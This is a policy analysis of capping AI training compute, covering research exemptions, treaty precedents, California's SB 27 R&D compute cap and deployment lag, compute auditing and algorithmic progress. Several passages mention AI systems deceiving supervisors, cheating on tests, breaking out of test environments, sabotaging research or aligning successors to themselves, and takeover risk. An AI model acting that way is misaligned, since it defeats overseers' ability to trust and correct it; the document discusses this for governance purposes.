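Article 2(8) is broader, though its exact scope is uncertain. It may cover all of a model's development, including the main training run. The exemption ends when the developer puts the system into service, which in Pistillo's view includes letting its own staff use it. That endpoint is reasonable in a law that mostly requires assessments and reports, because the developer can still complete them then. It would be too late for a training cap, because the prohibited model would already exist.

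Developers can exploit the boundary between exempt research and regulated work, and honest researchers may not know which side they are on. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, on AI in health care, lists ways to stay exempt, such as moving deployment abroad, feeding live data into a simulation or splitting a model across several systems. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns AI researchers that they may count as regulated providers, and that the Act's broad definitions make it hard to tell.

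New York avoids most of this by exempting institutions. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), the RAISE Act will not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also will not apply to Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's universities. California's law has no equivalent, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

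It is much easier to check whether a university is accredited than why it is training a model. The New York exemption also does the public very little harm, because the Act applies only from 10^26 operations, or about $140 million of rented chips, and few universities could pay for that. Under a cap, the same clause would be valuable to companies. A developer barred from training a model could donate the chips, lend the staff and let a university train it. A court might be able to prevent this by relying on the words "to the extent", but it would then have to determine the purpose of the training.

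### What treaties do about research

International law offers precedents for an open exemption, a small allowance and no exemption at all.

The 1946 whaling convention has a research exemption that lets any member government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many may be killed. After a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, Japan began a research hunt in the Antarctic. It sold the meat, which was legal because the convention directs governments to use whales killed for research.

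Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits for Japan's then-current Antarctic whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims, not what Japanese officials privately wanted. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. It had also not properly justified the numbers or looked hard enough at non-lethal methods.

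The International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic shows that a court can test a claim of research without establishing intent, which weakens the argument that purpose is unknowable. But the ruling came 27 years after the first research hunt, and Japan started a redesigned programme in 2015. A training run takes months, so the model would be finished long before the first hearing. By then the harm might be impossible to undo, whereas a whale population can recover from some bad years.

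The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows research on small, fixed quantities of the chemicals on its Schedule 1, which include sarin and mustard gas.

| Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted place | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 grams a year, for research or medicine | Any laboratory | None under the convention |
| 100 grams to 10 kilograms a year, for research or medicine | A facility approved by its government | Declaration and inspection |
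| Larger amounts, with no more than a tonne in the whole country | One small-scale facility | Declaration, inspection and limits on the size of equipment |

The allowance works because the danger of chemical weapons grows with quantity. An army needs many tonnes of sarin to fight a war, so a country limited to one tonne has little military use for it. Terrorists need far less, and the convention relies on national police to stop them.

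Negotiators on nuclear testing moved towards having no exemption for peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred explosions for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas-well fires, and the United States tried 27. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. In the same year, the American and Soviet governments agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, in a treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps. That treaty did not cover peaceful explosions, so the two governments had to negotiate another, signed in 1976, to apply the same limit to them. Otherwise, either side could have tested a bigger bomb by calling it a peaceful explosion.

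The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but instead accepted a clause that lets a later conference consider the idea, provided every country there agrees. The treaty has never entered into force, so it offers less guidance on enforcement than on drafting.

A very large training run is more like a nuclear explosion than a stock of chemicals. In both cases, what is built is the same whatever the builder intends, and one success may be all the builder needs. Anyone who has a model can also copy it in hours, which is not possible with a tonne of sarin. These are reasons against giving researchers even a small allowance above the cap.

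Below the cap, though, a compute law resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues would leave small runs alone and require approval for medium-sized ones, much as the convention leaves small laboratories alone and inspects larger facilities. Research could therefore continue below the cap, but whether that is enough depends on what researchers need.

### The case for an exemption

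The best reason for an exemption is safety research. Some problems appear only in very capable models. For example, the models of 2020 could not organise themselves to break out of a test environment, so nobody could have used them to study how agents do this. If larger models bring new problems, researchers who are not allowed to build them will not foresee those problems.

Whether research is exempt matters most to people who want a cap to be temporary. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years. But success with models below the cap is only indirect evidence about models above it, so someone will eventually have to train a larger model to find out whether the solutions still work.

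For now, researchers have plenty to study below the cap. The models of 2026 already deceive their supervisors and cheat on tests, and nobody has a reliable way to stop them. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, can be small. Researchers can also train a series of models at, for example, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, measure how often each one deceives its supervisors, and extrapolate to larger models. That would miss an ability that appears suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, but the possibility of such a surprise is also a reason to be careful about training the larger model.

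When researchers have learned what they can from models below the limit, legislators could raise the limit a little for everyone. A cap could go from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP after a public review of the evidence, and stay there while researchers studied the results. Researchers could then answer the same scientific question as they would under an exemption, but governments would decide openly whether to allow larger models, and no company could make that decision alone by describing its next model as safety research.

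An exemption would also do little for most safety researchers. University groups and nonprofits cannot pay for a training run above 10^27 FLOP, so almost no one would use it except the companies that build frontier models. Outside researchers would gain more from access to those companies' existing models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build systems that protect against dangerous AI, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). He may be right that defenders will need stronger models. But they would have to use those models to guard real networks, which no research exemption would allow, so his argument supports a higher cap or no cap at all.

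Academic freedom is a stronger objection to a low cap than to a high one, leaving aside any protection national constitutions give to research. No university could afford a training run that a limit of 10^27 FLOP would forbid, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid runs costing a couple of million dollars, which a well-funded department or a national research grant could cover. Under the MIRI agreement, scholars would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a $14,000 experiment, and they could reasonably object to that. Fixed limits at least spare researchers the uncertainty of the EU's rules, because they can work out in advance whether a project is under the limit.

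There is a good case for giving scientific models with narrow uses special treatment, because a model that forecasts the weather is unlikely to start a runaway. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the question hardly arises yet. Evo 2, a large DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a four-hundredth of Aguirre's limit, but it would be illegal under MIRI's. Evo 2 is also a poor example of a harmless model, because drafters of American rules set lower thresholds for biological models than for general ones. A blanket exemption for narrow science would cover some of the models that worry biosecurity experts most.

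### Approving exceptions one at a time

Governments could license individual research projects to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues would allow some exceptions, including for safety evaluations. Under a licensing system, an official decides before training starts, when refusal still prevents the model from existing. An exemption lets the developer decide first, and a court may review that decision years later.

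Japan's whaling permits were also licences, and they failed as a safeguard because the government that issued them wanted the hunt to go ahead. A national AI agency under pressure to keep up with a rival country would have a similar incentive to grant exceptions. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI agreement guard against this, and the test-ban treaty goes further by requiring consensus. A purely national cap has no such check, but legislators could require a public vote on each exception, which would at least make it embarrassing to approve many of them.

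Licence terms could address several objections to an exemption. Inspectors could watch the run and stop it if the model showed dangerous abilities. The licence could require the developer to spend a fixed share of its compute on testing during training, keep the model off any network that reaches the internet, and use it only for the stated project. But even with these terms, it would be impossible to prove that nobody had copied the weights. It would therefore make sense to license a large weather model and refuse a general-purpose one, even when the applicant is a respected safety team.

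### Limits on research itself

The MIRI agreement also restricts research that needs very little compute. Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

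Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. If research continued, methods would improve and the chip clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink about threefold each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery, or an approach to AI that needs few chips, could undermine the agreement with little warning.

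To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The agreement's drafters think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A researcher who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

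The closest precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

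Nuclear weapons research, however, began in secret and had few civilian uses. AI researchers have published most of their basic methods, which millions of people know. Cryptography is a closer match. Scher and colleagues mention it as a precedent because the United States used arms-export rules to hold back its civilian use until 1996. The precedent is not encouraging, because strong encryption software that a programmer released in 1991 spread around the world while the rules were still in force.

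The line between permitted and forbidden research would also be hard to draw. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly as a safety technique. The method also made language models into useful assistants and helped to start the commercial boom. An official reviewing the idea in 2017 could have classified it either way. Officials would face the same problem with a lot of alignment research under the MIRI agreement, and a cautious official would tend to forbid it.

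The agreement's drafters concede that even strict controls might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. They argue that a ban would still slow progress, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That seems right, and for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, slower progress may be worth the intrusion.

A cap can apply to research without these controls. Aguirre's plan has no such ban, so people could look for better methods with any legal amount of compute. The limit would grow weaker as they succeed, and he accepts that it may have to be lowered.

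## Caps on the share of compute spent on AI research and development

A developer that stays under a cap on training runs can still use many chips to look for better methods. Anthropic's IPO filing lists $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development (R&D), and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

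An R&D compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to developing more capable AI. California State Senator Josh Becker proposed such a cap on 7 December 2026, when he introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27). In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Becker's complaint that AI is "just moving too fast" and that the race between companies is eclipsing safety checks.

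### What SB 27 would require

The bill covers "very large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, published their analysis on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

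The bill's two main limits would start on 1 April 2027. The R&D compute cap would let these companies use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI R&D, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. The deployment lag would make a company wait before using a new model in its own research. During the wait, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The lag would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and run from the company's last change to the model's weights.

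The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the lag, so nobody can say how strict it would be. A cap of 60% would barely affect most companies, while a cap of 5% would come close to a moratorium.

The bill would restrict safety work less. A company could use its newest model for safety research on the first day, and from July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could require companies to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. The same office could slow AI progress in other ways. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the office might even be able to set absolute limits on how capable models may become. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

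Companies would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" describing what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

### A slower pace with no upper limit

Suppose a company owns the equivalent of a million H100s, which deliver about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% of full speed. If it uses two thirds of them for R&D, it can finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days. Under a 15% cap, the same run would take 193 days and leave no R&D compute for experiments during that time.

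Aguirre's cap would forbid that company to go any further, while the R&D cap would allow a run of 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP if the company were patient or rich enough. But the R&D cap also covers experiments and research agents, which a limit on single runs leaves out, and it applies to the company's whole effort from the first day.

A cap set as a fixed percentage also allows more R&D compute as a company's total compute grows. Cutting R&D from 66% of compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every seven months, as the capacity of the largest AI data centre has done recently, its R&D compute returns to its old level after 15 months. It then keeps growing at the old rate, 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap. To hold R&D compute constant, officials would have to halve the percentage every seven months.

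Under a 15% cap, a company that wants to do more research has an incentive to buy more chips and use the other 85% of its compute to sell cheap AI services. A company with many customers can do this easily, but one that relies on investors' money and has few customers cannot, even if its research is smaller and more careful. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports some parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional compute caps.

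### Keeping accounts of compute

Enforcing a cap requires someone to measure the share of compute spent on AI research and development. The most detailed method is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published three weeks before the bill. The paper proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. It includes an example of a company before and after this reallocation.

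| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D, including customer traffic that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company starts by logging every job on every chip. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. For a research job, the entry also includes the code, the datasets and pointers to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For inference, the entry gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer's agreement forbids keeping it.

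The company then converts all the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A job counts as capability work if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Training, experiments with new algorithms, and generating or filtering data all count, as do the agents that help with them.

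This rule is strict for safety researchers, since even reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have counted as capability work. But a mistake here would do much less harm than under MIRI's agreement, which would end prohibited research altogether. Under a cap on R&D, the team could continue its work and would only have to compete with other projects for part of the 15%.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed a way to avoid this sorting. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for "transparent" safety work, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that a company published all the code and results from the 25%, with a few exceptions, but wouldn't judge whether the work was really about safety. A company would have little reason to put its best capability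 research in the 25%, because its rivals could read it. But publication could spread methods that make everyone's models stronger, so the exceptions would matter a lot.

Dean and Larsen would have companies publish a disclosure about every two weeks, with the estimated allocation, the conversion rates between chips, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company classed as harmless, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute went to capability work, a sample of 30 would miss it about 4% of the time, provided the descriptions were honest. If 2% did, the sample would miss it more than half the time, but a company that cheated for a year would face 26 samples, which would make detection more likely.

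Under the proposal, companies would first make the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires under SB 53, and later in financial filings, where executives can face heavy penalties for false statements. The proposal acknowledges that executives may still lie, or that employees may conspire without the leadership knowing. Companies could also move research to outside compute or misclassify it without intending to deceive.

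The basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, then under a 15% cap, a company that reports spending 15% on AI research and development could be spending 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows.

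### The one-year estimate

In a repost of their proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

Any such estimate has to assume how much R&D compute the cap removes, how strongly progress depends on compute, and how soon the explosion would otherwise come. The dependence on compute is the hardest of these to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

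software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

AI research needs labour, which can be people or AI agents, to come up with ideas, and it needs compute to test them. Each input is therefore worth more when there is plenty of the other.

Cutting R&D's share of compute from 66% to 15% leaves it with 23% of the compute it had before. If the amount of labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.23^0.45 of its former speed, or about half. But AI agents run on the same chips, so if they do nearly all the research, the cap reduces labour as much as experiments, and progress falls to 23% of its former speed. The table applies both speeds to an explosion that would otherwise arrive after 4, 8 or 12 months of research at a steady pace.

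| Months until the explosion without a cap | Delay if labour is unaffected | Delay if labour falls with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 8 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 11 months | 41 months |

A year is well within this range, so the estimate is reasonable for people who expect an explosion soon. The longest delays in the last column are less believable because total compute would grow in the meantime. The table also assumes that companies comply fully and that researchers don't get better at choosing experiments when compute is scarce, though they surely would, at least somewhat.

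Tadepalli gives another reason to think compute matters. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli points out that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute, which accounts for part of the speed-up. After allowing for this, the share due to AI is below 50%. If so, a cap on R&D compute would limit one of the main causes of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the general result holds whichever formula is used, though the exact split varies.

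Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might provide an extra year or so, and call that "quite optimistic". They are more cautious about the bill than Larsen and Dean are about their own 15% cap.

### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a deployment lag, which he calls a waiting period, of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps nine months.

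A lag limits the speed of the loop in which each model helps build the next. If a model can't be used to build its successor for 90 days, the loop can repeat at most four times a year, even if training takes no time.

| Lag | Most turns of the loop in a year | Growth in effective training compute during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 2 times |
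| 9 months | 1.3 | 7.6 times |

The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods add another factor of three. At that pace, a researcher who has to use a 90-day-old model loses a little help. With a 14-day wait, the loss is barely noticeable.

The same 90-day lag would hold a company back far more if AI began to improve much faster. If a year's progress took a month, a 90-day-old model would be behind by three years' progress at today's pace. The restriction would therefore tighten as a runaway began, without any official having to notice.

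The wait also gives people time to find a model's problems before it helps build another. Lifland and colleagues worry that an advanced model might sabotage research or align its successor to itself instead of to its developers. Fourteen days looks short for this, since OpenAI's staff took more than a month to grasp the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered most or all of that period.

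A lag doesn't limit human researchers, older models or the size of training runs. If AI contributes little to research, the lag has little effect. It also restricts only what a company does with its own models, so under SB 27 a customer could use a new model for AI research on the day of its release.

### Choosing between a cap and a lag

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking the internal use of new models rather than moving compute. Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps are similarly good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has more effect later. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever is clearly more feasible. They say they may well change their minds.

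They also consider a freeze, which would bar any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, however old it is. A lag lets the permitted level rise as models age, but a freeze holds it constant until somebody decides to raise it. A freeze would stop the loop more reliably, though it brings back the problem of measuring capability.

In August, the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either minimum shares of compute or a lag. By December it supported a bill with both. The change makes sense because each mostly makes up for the other's weaknesses. A fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips, but a lag does not depend on how many chips they have. A short lag does little in the months before a runaway, which is when a cap has most of its effect.

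*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a lag would still require compute accounts. A company that wanted to break the rule would run its new model on chips that no auditor was watching, so an auditor has to account for all the chips before anyone can trust that the company has observed the lag. Even then, someone has to check what the model did, because SB 27 would allow a new model to repair a safety project's code but not to use the same work to speed up training.

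### Weaknesses in the bill

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but think one exemption could undo much of it. The lag applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP, and a company might also escape the cap by using only smaller models for its research. They believe methods are improving so quickly that a new model just under 10^25 FLOP could outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

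The claim about performance may be too strong. At the threefold annual improvement that MIRI cites, it would take about four years for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to match GPT-6 Astra, which used roughly a hundred times as much compute. It could take less time if the true rate is faster, or if the company trained the model specifically for AI research. But a law doesn't need to rely on exempt models staying behind. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a company that spends billions could train a new exempt model every week.

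The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company divides identical chips equally between training and serving customers, and the chips run at 40% of full speed in training and 10% in serving customers. R&D takes 80% of the company's compute if the company counts the operations the chips perform, but 50% if it counts the operations they could perform at full speed. A company with several kinds of chips has more freedom, because it can also choose which chips to use for research. Dean and Larsen's common unit, with published conversion rates, would remove much of this problem.

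Frontier companies could also get around the limits by outsourcing. A startup that spends less than $1 billion could do AI research with a frontier company's newest model, with no lag, and its compute would not count toward that company's cap. The frontier company might then obtain the results. A company could also stay below the $1 billion threshold by shifting enough work to smaller models, because only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward it.

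The bill does not require independent verification of the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit before then. If the cap gains a year of extra time, that year would be over before anyone outside the companies had confirmed that they complied.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but this percentage is also blank. Anthropic spends about $1 million on compute every half hour, so unless the percentage is substantial, some companies might pay the fines rather than comply.

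The bill's supporters also fear that it will come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and his co-authors expect it later that year. A legislature would have to move unusually fast for the rules to start on 1 April. If these forecasts are several years too early, the start date is less pressing, but the 10^25 exemption is more of a concern because small models will have longer to improve.

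Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has doubts about putting pacing into practice at all. The gaps in SB 27 support such doubts, since its sponsors have yet to settle any of the important numbers or define the lag precisely enough to enforce. Mowshowitz acknowledges that such a law could be badly implemented and would not have endorsed the idea a year earlier, but he now thinks waiting is riskier.

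### The cost to customers and to the country

A cap on R&D frees compute, and the bill's supporters hope that much of it will go to safety research. An economic question is whether the compute for safety research should come from customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer at each level of danger and waits longer for better services.

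In Gan's baseline, taking compute only from customers, and taking more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Rules that also cut capability research lower it by at most one more percentage point. This is a reason to consider a minimum share for safety even without a cap on research, and California's emergency office could set that minimum. The result is weaker evidence against a cap, because the model leaves out the long delays that many supporters of a cap want, including time for governments to negotiate. Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability, which rules out such delays.

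American officials will also ask whether the United States can slow down without falling behind China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks it can, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15% of their compute for R&D and Chinese companies used 66% of theirs, the American companies would still have twice as much R&D compute. In August, Lifland and colleagues added that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal.

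The comparison changes when made company by company, a difficulty Parrack also raises. If China pooled all its chips in one project while four equal American companies worked separately, each company would have only about half the Chinese project's R&D compute.

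## How long a cap holds as algorithms and chips improve

Companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a training cap fixed in FLOP allows more capable models every year. The same cap might prevent companies from reaching a given capability for most of a decade or for little more than a year, depending on how fast methods improve.

### The decay formula

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. After t years, a cap of C FLOP allows models that would have needed

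C × g^t

FLOP when the law took effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of hardware: better algorithms have the same effect as a larger fleet of chips. A capability that at first needs K times the cap comes within reach after

t = ln(K) / ln(g)

years. The table gives this time in years for several values of g.

| Yearly improvement g | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
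| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The last column is roughly the gap between MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. If MIRI's agreement did not also restrict research, a developer could legally train a model as capable as Astra after about six years at g = 3, or three years at g = 10.

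A fixed cap still slows progress in the meantime. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so if methods improve threefold a year (g = 3), the combined gain is 15-fold a year. A cap removes the fivefold growth in compute, which reduces overall growth, measured in orders of magnitude, to 41% of its former pace. With g = 10 it falls only to 59%, so when methods improve faster, a cap slows progress less and also holds for less time.

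### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure that MIRI cites comes from a 2024 study of language models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study, but most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and compares models' scores with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. For models with the best algorithms of their time, the estimate is about ninefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5.

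The highest serious estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability. That minimum falls 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews this literature and guesses that methods improve tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. Few developers disclose their training compute, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long, so many estimates depend on a handful of models. This can produce implausible results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and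 about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone implies that methods improve more than 200-million-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That drop also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both influences. Prices in their data fell five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms accounted for only about threefold. Because even that figure is based on the price of running models, it is a better guide to how fast an inference cap weakens than to how fast a training cap does.

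Progress also varies between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, the limit fitted to older models still described newer ones, while in mathematical reasoning it kept rising. The stable limits are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year on every task. But the study counts only pre-training compute, and some of the gain in mathematics may come from longer post-training, which a legal count would include.

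### Why g might fall under a cap

Every estimate of g comes from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and some of the measured gains seem to depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. According to Ho, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The advantage grows with scale, so a developer that enlarges its runs saves more compute from the same invention. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a log scale), and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data accounts for most of the rest.

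Ho calculates that their results imply an improvement of only about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. Even that estimate requires a long extrapolation, because their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP.

Under a cap, developers could no longer gain these growing savings or distil new models from ever larger teachers. Distillation inflates measured progress when nobody counts the teacher's compute. Ho points out that it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but does not raise the highest capability available at a given amount of compute.

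Better data is the main reason to expect g to stay high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain this and thinks most of the improvement comes from better training data. A cap would not affect most work on data. Three therefore seems a reasonable working value for g under a cap, though a legislature should plan for the possibility that it is ten.

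### What it takes to find a better method

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a tight enough cap might slow the algorithmic improvement that weakens it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, checked this against 36 past pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. Barnett estimated from each innovation's original paper the total compute used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The table shows six of the innovations, with hardware speed converted to H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

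| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for experiments | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design of most current language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.08 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the same calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads a model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines several ways of dividing a training run | Negligible | 480 |
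| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance parameters against data | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no compute. Many of these nine produce exactly the same mathematical result as the method they replace, so researchers can check them with a brief run, sometimes on hundreds of chips, instead of training a whole model.

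Barnett considers two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the number of operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. A FLOP cap would have blocked the Chinchilla study but not ZeRO, which a hardware cap would have blocked. In many other cases, though, researchers can get around a hardware cap by running fewer chips for longer.

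Even a FLOP cap at the level of GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a hardware cap of eight H100s would either one have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, American export controls on chips probably do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

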